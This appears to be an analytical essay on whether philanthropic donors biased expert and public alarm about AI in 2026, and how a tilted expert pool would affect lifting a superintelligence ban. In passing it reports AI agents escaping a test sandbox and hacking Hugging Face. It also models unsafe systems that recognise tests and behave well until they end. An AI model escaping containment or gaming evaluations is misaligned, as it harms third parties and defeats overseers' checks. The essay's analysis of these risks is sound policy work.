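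This record deserves some weight in judging the danger. The median expert on the 2026 panel thinks catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow, so people who wrongly expected slow progress should probably raise their estimates of the risk. But the worried group's final estimate in the adversarial collaboration was about 170 times the sceptics', and a fivefold increase would close only a small part of that gap. The two groups also agreed almost exactly on whether very capable AI would arrive by 2100. They disagreed about what it would do afterwards. Test scores can't show who is right about that, and forecasters have no past predictions of human extinction to learn from, as they do for progress in mathematics or programming.

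### A test for a funding effect

To measure pessimist capture, a funder could ask each of its next applicants for a private risk estimate, using the same question for all of them, and then divide them at random into two groups. Assessors would choose grantees in the usual way in one group and award blind grants in the other. The difference between the two sets of grantees' average estimates would be the extent of capture. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already changes its assessors from round to round, so it could try this without much reorganisation.

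The number of people needed is a serious obstacle. A standard deviation of 25 percentage points is plausible for individual estimates, given how widely the published ones vary. With that much variation, the funder would need about 390 grantees from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual significance level. Several funders would probably have to pool their results over a few years.

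The same funders could test whether receiving money changes people's views by having successful applicants and near misses surveyed again two years later. Horizon could do the same with its fellows. This would take fewer people, because each person's first answer would help predict the second. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 140 people in each group would be enough. Someone other than the donors would have to collect the estimates and keep them confidential, because grantees who think a funder might read their answers have a reason to give the ones the funder expects.

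## The claim that the alarm of 2026 was organised

The most political version of the charge is that the donors manufactured the alarm about AI, rather than just biasing expert opinion. Trump administration officials and their allies took it up in 2026, when prominent people in the AI industry began calling for slower development. There is good evidence that advocacy groups, some using the donors' money, helped publicise that year's warnings, but no good evidence that donors staged the events behind the warnings or paid anyone to feign fear.

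### A $1 billion plot

In November 2025 Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, claimed on X that donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed "propaganda money" from effective altruist billionaires, which he said had paid for a global publicity campaign. Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and estimated that these donors had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. She concluded that the movement was "a top down one".

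Her total is believable, since Open Philanthropy alone committed $519 million to AI safety in 2024 and 2025. But the total covers money for studying and reducing the risk, and much of that goes to technical research that few voters will hear about. So it is a poor estimate of what the donors spent persuading the public.

Sacks's other evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The gap is weak evidence of donors' influence because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a technology the government promotes. A better test would compare the United States with rich democracies where the donors spend almost nothing. If people there distrust AI just as much, the donors' money is probably not the reason for Americans' distrust.

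Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about EA, told Roytburg that the public mostly worries about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He also pointed out that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and saw enormous potential in AI. That statement doesn't address whether the organisation's grants had changed public opinion.

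### Slogans and memos

The Trump administration made effective altruism an official enemy in September 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for slower AI development. Trump described fears of AI as a hoax. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described the posts as part of a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

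A memo attacking the movement then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House, so the common description "a White House memo" is slightly misleading. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built its network. The memo also dwelt on abortion, veganism and shrimp, without tying them directly to Dario Amodei.

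Both Amodeis deny being effective altruists, but this doesn't settle the question, because Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky and many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to the movement. Still, the memo's list of unpopular beliefs has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, complains that the author brought up his most controversial ethical views without showing that they had influenced the movement. Singer says he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction. He cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61 per cent would have spent the movement's resources on present suffering and 35 per cent on long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He admits that concern about AI has grown a great deal since.

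Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, made a similar point to AFP in November, in the article Khaleej Times carried. He said that AI safety was the movement's most emphasised cause but that global health had received much more money for many years. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments for 2026 roughly match its spending on global health, so his point is weaker now than it would have been in 2024. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist also at the movement's New York conference, said that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI risk very seriously even today. He meant this as praise, but Sacks could cite it in support of his own view.

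The Economist editorial carried by Hindustan Times criticised both sides. It complained that the administration's allies found it easier "to play the nerd than the ball", and noted that many recent incidents resembled scenarios that effective altruists had described years earlier. But it also called effective altruism dangerous, because many of its members in Silicon Valley think that only they can be trusted with AI. Shyam Sankar of the defence contractor Palantir had made a cruder version of this objection. Yáñez-Richards reported for the news agency EFE that Sankar compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, on the grounds that in both an enlightened few want to restrict other people for those people's own good. This objection is about who should hold power, so its strength doesn't depend on whether the alarm was organised.

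The movement's opponents were organised too. Before Amodei had dinner with Trump on 27 September, someone circulated a second hostile brief that imitated Trump's posting style. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, could not establish where it came from. If organised messaging proved a belief false, the administration's reassurances about AI would be as suspect as the warnings.

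### Three links in the Stanford Review

In October 2026, the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published the most detailed case that the alarm was organised. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. By its account, they exploited a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July, an open letter from AI company employees and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Its evidence is mostly ties between the people involved, including grants, past jobs, forum accounts, a shared home and past romantic relationships. Three of these ties show how much the evidence varies in quality.

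Steven Adler helps lead Guidelight AI Standards, one of two non-profits that supported the open letter. The Review connects him to the movement partly through an earlier job at the Roots of Progress Institute. It calls the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist" but offers no evidence for this. Crawford is best known for his part in progress studies, a movement to understand and speed up technological and economic progress. Some people belong to both movements, but having worked for Crawford is little evidence that someone wants to slow technology down.

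The letter's other supporter was Encode AI, an advocacy group. The Review connects Encode to the movement through two of the group's funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, and claims that Tallinn founded and now leads both. He co-founded the institute and sits on its board, but Tegmark is its president. Encode does have a financial link to Tallinn. *Follow the Power*, an Amuse on X newsletter that defends Sacks, reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025.

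The Review is right that Coefficient is among the largest donors to Redwood Research, which co-wrote an independent report on the July attack. But OpenAI, which had more to lose from an exaggerated report than anyone, brought Redwood in. Redwood's funding is relevant to judging its report, but it is weak evidence of a plan to exploit the attack.

### Why everyone seems to know everyone

In a small field with few donors, an investigator can find funding ties behind almost any event. Suppose that 60 per cent of independent AI safety groups receive money from the same few donors, and that five groups, chosen at random, comment on an accident. The probability that at least one of the five receives money from those donors is 99 per cent, and the probability that at least three do is 68 per cent, even though nobody coordinated the comments. Since an investigator would expect to find such ties with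 or without a plot, finding them barely changes the odds that there was one.

Counting more kinds of tie makes each one weaker evidence of coordination. The Review's method, for example, would connect Sacks to the campaign he condemns, because he and Elon Musk both worked at PayPal in its early years and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

Ties still matter, because they show that several apparently separate voices may not be independent, and they give a journalist good reason to look for messages, drafts and payments. Such evidence could show coordination if it revealed that a group had prepared its reaction to an event before the public could have known about it, that supposedly independent statements came from one draft, or that a donor had paid someone on condition that they made a particular claim.

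### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The best evidence of organised publicity concerns Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher. In a thread on X on 8 September 2026, he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had worked previously, of "gambling with our lives". The thread drew more than 170 million views.

According to Amuse on X, The Wall Street Journal published an interview with the Anthropic researcher who resigned at 7.46 pm, 18 minutes before he posted the thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers. Yet Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that three well-known AI safety advocates shared his announcement within 15 minutes. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The fourteenth person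 to share it was a Coefficient Giving programme officer.

Coxon said in an interview for Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that he had decided on his own to leave the industry and had then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. Some of those people would naturally have been waiting for his post. He doesn't claim that everyone who noticed his new account that evening found it by chance, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

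The news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon on media appearances, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Pirate Wires relied on two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him an interview for 9 September. That day a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he replied, "Not at all." If Pirate Wires is right, his answer was at best misleading. The firm's past clients include Yudkowsky but also Timnit Gebru, who studies AI's present harms, so its involvement isn't by itself evidence that the donors were involved.

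Townhall reports that Good Ventures had given Coxon a $20,000 scholarship in 2022, but the four-year gap makes it less plausible that the money was a bribe. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that he also left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested. Because the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, that equity could easily have been worth more than the scholarship.

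Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks the movement manipulated the media but that Coxon's fear is sincere. In his view, Coxon had long believed in AI doom, took jobs at the companies, and later chose his moment to speak. If so, the scholarship is an example of donors helping someone who was probably already worried, which supports the second premise of the charge but doesn't suggest that they told him what to say.

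Even Amuse on X concedes that "no document shows Tallinn directing a post". It would be most useful to know who paid the communications firm, if anyone did, and when the firm first spoke to Coxon. A donor who paid for publicity after Coxon had decided to resign would have helped spread his message, but approaching him before that decision with an offer of money or a draft would have been much closer to what Sacks alleges.

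Sacks made a better point about the content of the thread. Coxon revealed no hidden incident or document, and when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." He made a forecast and claimed that colleagues privately shared his fears. At least one senior colleague agreed with him in public. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, called Coxon correct and said that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the decade above 10 per cent. His statements support Coxon's account of what people inside the companies think, but they don't show that those people's forecasts are right.

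### Whether events changed minds

The rival explanation is that events caused the alarm. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two companies disclosed the attack themselves.

The attack seriously weakens the claim that the alarm was manufactured, because no donor could have scheduled it and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want to avoid it. The Stanford Review itself calls it a "standalone cybersecurity incident", which is hard to reconcile with a premeditated effort. The Review's timeline describes people reacting quickly. Two days after the disclosure, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a bill in response, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of an existing one. Advocates who have expected such an accident for years will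 already have proposals ready.

A week after the disclosure, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that Guidelight and Encode had supported. They asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Any open letter needs someone to draft it and collect signatures, so the two non-profits' help is unsurprising, and that help doesn't explain why so many people signed a request that could reduce the value of their own shares. However, the letter leaves out colleagues who read it and disagreed, so it can't show how widely employees shared its view. Some signatories may also have entered the industry through donor-funded training programmes.

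Critics suspect that the industry's support has another explanation: the biggest companies want rules that would hold back their smaller rivals, much as Stigler would have predicted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the worry about AI, replies in his newsletter thezvi that companies with that plan would not discourage their own employees from talking about extinction. His reply is good but not conclusive, because an executive could want strict rules and still prefer to control what staff say.

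Mowshowitz describes a cascade in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. Robert O'Callahan, for example, resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought progress was already too fast. Giving up a good job is stronger evidence of sincerity than signing a letter. But a cascade can also spread a mistake, since people who join late may be relying on the courage of those who went first rather than new evidence.

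Singer cites an Ipsos poll from March 2026, before any of this happened, in which 66 per cent of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down. After Coxon's resignation, nearly 80 per cent supported slowing or stopping it in another poll, which Mowshowitz quotes. The two polls may have worded the question differently, so they can't establish how much opinion moved. Sacks could answer that the donors had been spending for a decade before March.

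The pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, found that 80 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years, and 64 per cent thought it could threaten humanity's survival. Given the second figure, Adelstein's distinction between the public's fears and the billionaires' seems to hold less well than it did. But voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, roughly level with crime, even after it had risen as much in one week as over the whole previous year.

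Donations that grew over ten years can't easily explain a jump in a single week, but events or publicity can. Coxon posted his thread seven weeks after the Hugging Face attack was disclosed, and the Hindustan Times profile argues that the year's earlier incidents had not captured the world's attention until he resigned. A young man who had just quit his job reached far more people with the same facts than a technical report could.

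### Amplifying a real event

Some groups have tried to turn concern about AI into political pressure. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, by the news site Protos, describes Irreplaceable, a campaign that launched on 28 August and planned student walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. It offered organisers $2,000 a week and did not name its donors. One of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety, where the campaign originated, according to the founder of an AI safety fellowship. Other staff came from climate groups such as the Sunrise Movement. A campaign that presents itself as a grassroots movement should say who funds it, though students who join a walkout may be sincere.

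Amplification can mislead people even if every warning is true. Suppose that safety tests produce ten newsworthy results in a year, two alarming and eight reassuring, and that campaigners publicise 90 per cent of the alarming ones and 10 per cent of the reassuring ones. On average, the public then hears of 1.8 alarming results and 0.8 reassuring ones, so about 69 per cent of the news is alarming, compared with 20 per cent of the results. AI companies have reason to favour the reassuring results instead, and nobody has measured which side's selection has the greater effect. Donors have helped pay for the campaigners' side through advocacy groups and journalism fellowships, while much of the industry's super PAC money supports the companies' side.

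Critics can therefore fairly argue that donors amplified the alarm of 2026 and helped it spread faster. This claim is much smaller than Sacks's and concerns the public more than experts. The added publicity affects experts mainly if they mistake repetition for confirmation. Twenty-seven members of Congress shared Coxon's thread, but it was one person's testimony, and twenty groups that denounce the Hugging Face attack are all describing the same attack. Experts can set the publicity aside and judge how dangerous such agents are by studying what the agents did.

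## How a tilted expert pool would act on a consensus condition

Experts who lean towards pessimism would keep a ban on superintelligence in place longer than a balanced group would, but their pessimism alone would not make the ban permanent. The length of the delay depends on who votes, how large a majority counts as a consensus and how much evidence researchers can gather while the ban lasts. The Statement on Superintelligence specifies none of these. The body that would judge consensus does not exist, so the fourth premise of the charge, that the donors' experts would be the judges, is a guess.

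### Who would have the power to lift a ban

The bills introduced so far would not give experts that power. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It would also pause other advanced AI development, but only until a federal regulator set safety rules. Even if scientists unanimously agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would stand until Congress passed another law, as Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill was still in committee after Democrats won both chambers in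 November.

A British bill would also ban superintelligence outright. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it and the MP Alex Sobel introduced it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

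The closest thing to a worked-out consensus condition is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Tallinn helped to fund. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote the treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, to show how the Statement's prohibition could work. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and had reached "an established consensus" that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a development project that the whole world could monitor. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Both countries have strong commercial and military reasons to want powerful AI, so the council would be unlikely to serve philanthropists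 who wanted to stop it.

Under all three proposals, politicians would make the decision with advice from experts. The donors' grantees could still have a lot of influence, because few politicians would want to legalise superintelligence while prominent scientists were warning that it might kill everyone. But the charge is strongest against a law that gave experts the final decision, so this section examines that case.

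### How much evidence an expert would need

Suppose each expert votes to lift the ban once they put the chance of disaster below 1 per cent, which means odds of 1 to 99. An expert who starts at 50 per cent has even odds and needs evidence of safety with a likelihood ratio of 99. An expert who starts at 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a ratio of 11. An expert who starts at 99 per cent has odds of 99 to 1 and needs a ratio of 99 times 99, or 9,801.

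Evidence on that scale would have to come from many studies. If the studies are independent, their ratios multiply, so four studies with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 16. The table also shows how many studies each expert would need if each study had a ratio of 1.2.

| Expert's starting estimate | Ratio needed | Studies needed, ratio 2 each | Studies needed, ratio 1.2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
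| 10% | 11 | 4 | 14 |
| 25% | 33 | 6 | 20 |
| 50% | 99 | 7 | 26 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 14 | 51 |

Pessimism among experts would delay the end of the ban by less than one might expect. An expert who starts at 50 per cent needs only three more good studies than one who starts at 10 per cent to reach the same estimate. The median leader at the 2026 safety summit, at 25 per cent, would need two more than the median machine-learning researcher, at 10 per cent. If researchers finished one good study a year, a body that thought like the median leader would therefore lift the ban two years later than one that thought like the median researcher. The comparison is rough because both groups estimated the chance of catastrophe from AI in general, and an expert judging a particular system might start higher or lower.

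If the studies were weak, the same difference in opinion would lengthen a ban by six years. Funders who wanted to shorten any ban could therefore do as much by funding more informative tests as by hiring people who are less worried.

The threshold matters even more than the starting estimate. Nuclear regulators, as Tegmark described them in a debate carried by The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, require a company to show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. If experts on superintelligence insisted on a chance of disaster below 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, those who started at 10 per cent would need 11 good studies instead of 4, and those who started at 50 per cent would need 14 instead of 7. The stricter threshold would add seven studies for each group, while the difference between their starting estimates adds only three.

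Donors could influence that standard without changing anyone's risk estimate. A longtermist has reason to demand a much lower risk than someone who counts only people alive today. The early fellowship that asked applicants for "alignment" with longtermist priorities would have favoured people with strict standards as well as, or instead of, people with high risk estimates. Surveys that collect only probabilities of catastrophe would not detect this selection for strict standards.

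### Why a few pessimists can matter more than the average

How long a group takes to reach consensus depends on the member whose agreement completes the required majority, not on the group's average estimate. If consensus requires 90 per cent to agree, any bloc larger than 10 per cent can prevent it. If it requires 60 per cent, the bloc must be larger than 40 per cent.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 experts, 60 start at 10 per cent, 30 at 50 per cent and 10 at 99 per cent. Selective funding then replaces five of the least worried members with five of the most worried.

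| | Balanced body (60, 30, 10) | Tilted body (55, 30, 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting estimate | 30.9% | 35.4% |
| Good studies needed for 60% agreement | 4 | 7 |
| Good studies needed for 90% agreement | 7 | 14 |

Replacing five people raises the average by less than five points but doubles the wait under the 90 per cent rule. This is the critics' best case, because it suggests that even modest capture by pessimists could have a large effect. The example works only because the balanced body was already on the edge of both majorities. If it had started with 65 calm members, 30 in the middle and 5 extreme pessimists, the same replacement would not have changed the wait under either rule.

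The funders' effect on a consensus therefore depends on whether they have added people at the pessimistic extreme, which is hard to tell from published averages and medians. Funders who mostly hired people who put the risk at 25 per cent would have made the field more pessimistic but would hardly delay a 90 per cent consensus, because those people would agree long before the last holdouts.

### A survey, a panel or a vote of specialists

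A survey of machine-learning researchers would dilute the donors' influence most. Nobody has counted how many of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacts depend on AI safety grants, but suppose it is 1,000, which is probably an overestimate. That would be 5 per cent of the researchers contacted, too few to block even a 90 per cent consensus. Low response rates could change that. If 30 per cent of the grantees replied and only 10 per cent of everyone else did, the grantees would be about 14 per cent of respondents and could block the consensus if they all voted the same way.

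Only about a quarter of respondents to the December 2024 survey put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent or less, so about three-quarters would presumably vote to keep a ban today. The great majority of those people do not work for the donors' grantees. Even if the organisers excluded everyone with an AI safety grant, the survey would still be far from showing a consensus for lifting the ban.

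An appointed panel is the most likely choice, because governments already use them. For example, the International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. Bengio chairs the report, and his non-profit has taken money from several of the donors, but governments nominated most of the panel. The Sanders bill would also create a department advised by "the most knowledgeable scientists in our country", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which does not specify who would choose them.

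Small panels exaggerate small differences in the profession. Suppose governments pick a panel of 30 experts at random when one expert in ten still opposes lifting the ban. Four opponents would prevent a 90 per cent majority, and the chance of picking at least four is 35 per cent. If selective funding had raised opposition in the profession from one in ten to one in five, that chance would be 88 per cent. Under a 60 per cent rule, blocking would take 13 opponents, and the chance of picking at least that many would be only 0.3 per cent even with one in five experts opposed.

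Governments, however, choose whom to appoint, and an administration that calls fears of AI a hoax could easily fill a panel with people who agree. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and opposes the Statement, compared two panels in his debate with Tegmark. If the Supreme Court had to vote on whether a powerful new model would take over the world, he expected all nine justices to say no. A panel of union representatives and other interested parties, told more vaguely to consider dangers and the economy, might reject the same model because it threatened jobs. Whoever appoints the members and writes their instructions could therefore outweigh any effect donors had had on the pool.

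A vote of AI safety specialists would give the donors' grantees the most weight. If 60 per cent of the voters depended on the donors, they could block a consensus under either rule by voting together. The share might well be that high if the vote left out safety staff at AI companies. But sharing a funder does not make people vote together. Half of the leaders at the 2026 summit put the risk at 25 per cent or less and would need at most six good studies, while the other half might need many more.

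The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a vote of specialists and weak for a survey of the wider profession. For an appointed panel, it depends on who is appointed. Critics have not explained why a government would choose a vote of specialists, and their allies now control many of the appointments that an American panel would require.

Pessimists without grants would block a consensus just as effectively. Hinton's view would count the same whether his worries come from decades of research or from a foundation. A legislator who wanted to know whether donors caused a deadlock would have to ask whether excluding the grantees would end it.

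### When delay becomes permanent

In the threshold model, pessimism alone does not make the ban permanent if superintelligence can be safe, because even an expert who starts at 99 per cent eventually agrees to lift it.

The simplest possibility is that some experts would not accept any evidence. No evidence could change the estimate of someone who is certain of disaster, but a high estimate alone does not show that an expert is closed to evidence. Tegmark told Ball that without regulation he thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of superintelligence, but he also said what might change his mind. He and three students had found that a popular proposal for supervising superintelligence failed 92 per cent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario, and he invited anyone with a better method to publish it. An expert at 90 per cent would need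 a combined ratio of 891, or ten good studies. Experts can say they are open to evidence without being so, but the worried group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did lower its median estimate slightly.

A ban could also become permanent by stopping researchers from doing the studies. This is Ball's main objection to the Statement. He argues that finding out whether superintelligence is safe would require building at least large parts of one and testing it in a constrained setting, not just speculating. But a ban would make that illegal for everyone except a specially authorised group, which he fears would become a monopoly or a global government cartel. When the Statement came out, he wrote that he would have kept quiet if it had called for a permanent ban, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The condition bothered him because he could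 not see how research would continue while it applied. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Statement and had assumed that the organisers added the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues shows that the problem Ball describes is real. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. It would also restrict research on better algorithms, although people could still use and study existing models. Researchers could gain years of experience in controlling those models, but a doubter could always reply that a superintelligence would behave differently. Scher and colleagues seem to answer this with a monitored development project, one of their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. The project would allow more realistic tests, but it would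 closely resemble the authorised group that Ball fears.

Even plentiful tests might not be enough if they all share a flaw. Suppose that a safe system always passes a test and an unsafe one passes half the time, so each pass has a ratio of 2. Suppose also that an unsafe system has a 5 per cent chance of being able to recognise every test and behave well until it is over. An unsafe system then has at least a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, however many the researchers run, so the combined ratio can never exceed 20. An expert who starts at 10 per cent needs a ratio of 11 and would be satisfied after five passes, but one who starts at 50 per cent needs a ratio of 99, which tests of this kind could never provide.

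Here an open-minded expert with a middling estimate would reason correctly and still block the ban's removal indefinitely. More of the same tests would not help. Researchers would need a different kind of evidence, perhaps from a way of reading a system's goals directly, that cut the chance of undetected deception to about 1 per cent. The worry is plausible, since Mondaq reports research by Britain's AI Security Institute suggesting that cheating by AI models could become harder to detect as they become more capable.

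Only the third route depends on donors. Suppose all 100 members of an expert body oppose lifting the ban, and each year new evidence persuades a tenth of the remaining opponents. If retiring members' replacements have the same mix of opinions as everyone else, opposition falls to 40 per cent within 9 years and below 10 per cent within 22. Now suppose that ten members retire each year and donors fill every vacancy with an opponent. Opposition then never falls below about 53 per cent, so the ban stays in place however many years this evidence accumulates.

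For this to happen, donors would have to control all the appointments and keep finding qualified people whom the accumulating evidence had not persuaded. They would also have to want the ban to continue, which the largest donor probably does not. But grantmakers could produce the same result unintentionally if they sincerely regarded remaining doubts as a sign of good judgement. Choosing members by lot from a broad list of researchers, for fixed terms, would prevent this more reliably than any donor's promise to be neutral.

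A ban could also fail long before any of these problems arose. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, so a ban that did not also stop that research would become steadily harder to enforce. Expert opinion would hardly matter if leaders who suspected a secret project abandoned the treaty and built superintelligence themselves, which Scher and colleagues admit could happen.

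### A pool that leans towards industry

A body tilted the other way would lift the ban too soon. Suppose again that an unsafe system has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test, that the tests are independent and that one failure is enough to keep the ban. A group of company researchers who initially put the risk at 1.5 per cent would fall below the 1 per cent threshold after a single pass.

| Starting estimate of the deciding voter | Passes required | Chance that an unsafe system gets through |
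|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 4 | 6% |
| 50% | 7 | 0.8% |
| 99% | 14 | 0.006% |

Members who started below 1 per cent would require no tests. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that killed large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent, and anyone who really held that estimate would vote to lift the ban on the first day. According to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, however, Ball later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot and considered the concept unserious.

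In the table, waiting for seven passes instead of four requires three more studies and makes approving an unsafe system eight times less likely. But if most of the systems that companies propose would be safe, the longer wait also delays many good ones, and people may die of diseases that those systems could have helped to cure. Someone who thinks the benefits are enormous and the danger remote can reasonably prefer the shorter wait. Tegmark said he would accept waiting 20 years for superintelligence, because controllable AI tools could supply most of the medical and economic benefits in the meantime.

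He also thinks the judges should be independent experts with no money at stake, which in his view excludes people who work for the companies. The rule is sensible, but applied consistently it would also exclude many safety researchers. Someone whose next grant depends on the danger remaining serious has money at stake too, though much less than an employee with shares in Anthropic. Barring both would leave mainly academics with public grants or secure salaries. Computer science has many of them, but relatively few have studied how to control very capable AI, so the panel would be more independent but somewhat less expert.

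### Who has to prove what

The consensus condition puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence. Ball thinks anyone proposing a new system of advance approval should first meet a high burden themselves, and that supporters of the ban have not. He expects superintelligence of some form within 20 years, but he told Robert Wiblin that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to what people want instead of anticipating it.

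One of Ball's arguments is that nobody can prove a negative. American aviation regulators, he said, require a manufacturer to show that turbine blades and other parts meet technical standards engineers developed through long experience, not to prove that its plane will never crash. No such standards exist for superintelligence. Tegmark replied that companies could make a quantitative case that the risk was small, as makers of drugs and nuclear reactors do, and that if none could do this yet, waiting was the right result. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, agreed with Ball that nobody could strictly prove a superintelligence safe, but thought the test should be whether the risk had become acceptable. In the threshold model, consensus likewise depends on whether experts find the risk acceptable. A panel that read the condition as a demand for proof would never lift the ban, whoever funded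 its members.

Ball's argument about side effects is harder to answer. He said the American drug regulator was built around the idea that a disease works much the same way in everyone, so it relies on average results from large trials and has trouble with treatments designed for one patient. Companies that run those expensive trials now have an interest in keeping the system. An AI regulator could likewise lock in mistaken assumptions, and established businesses could use it to block competitors. If Ball is right, an industry with profits to protect would be the interest group most likely to capture the process, and the donors would be a secondary concern.

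He also doubts that a law could define superintelligence without banning useful systems. The definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* supports him, because it includes AI that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a much lower threshold than the Statement's. Some people would argue that existing systems already meet it. The British bill avoids the problem by defining superintelligence through its ability to defeat or bypass human authorities, according to Mondaq. Tegmark prefers this sort of approach, in which the law lists unacceptable harms and companies must show that their systems will not cause them.

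Tegmark said the Statement was deliberately vague. He argued that people could agree children should not work in factories before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour", and he hoped public agreement about superintelligence would likewise lead experts to work out the details. Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to put into practice than one on superintelligence. Both points are fair, but vagueness is a weakness when the question is whether a ban could ever end. If a law did not define how large a majority is needed, who judges and how much risk is acceptable, anyone who disliked the result could claim that no consensus had been reached.

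Ball conceded that his preferred remedy, suing companies after they cause harm, would not work for the largest disasters, because the damages would exceed anything a company could pay. He supports some advance rules for biological risks, where he can trace each step from a model's abilities to an outbreak, but he has not seen an equally concrete account of how AI would cause extinction. Tegmark thinks learning from accidents worked for cars but stops working when even one mistake is too many, as with hydrogen bombs. Much of their disagreement therefore comes from their risk estimates, which differ by a factor of about 9,000.

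The burden of proof matters most when experts are divided. Suppose half the profession thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build and half does not. With the same experts and the same funding, a rule that bans development until 90 per cent agree it is safe would keep the ban, while a rule that allows development until 90 per cent agree it is dangerous would let it continue. Critics who fear that biased experts could delay superintelligence are therefore partly objecting to a default under which honest disagreement would delay it too.

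### Whether the public would correct the experts

The Statement's second condition, strong public buy-in, gives the public a check on the experts in only one direction. Because both conditions must hold before the ban is lifted, the public can stop experts from lifting it but cannot lift it over their objections. The condition therefore protects against a panel that leans towards industry, but not against one captured by pessimists.

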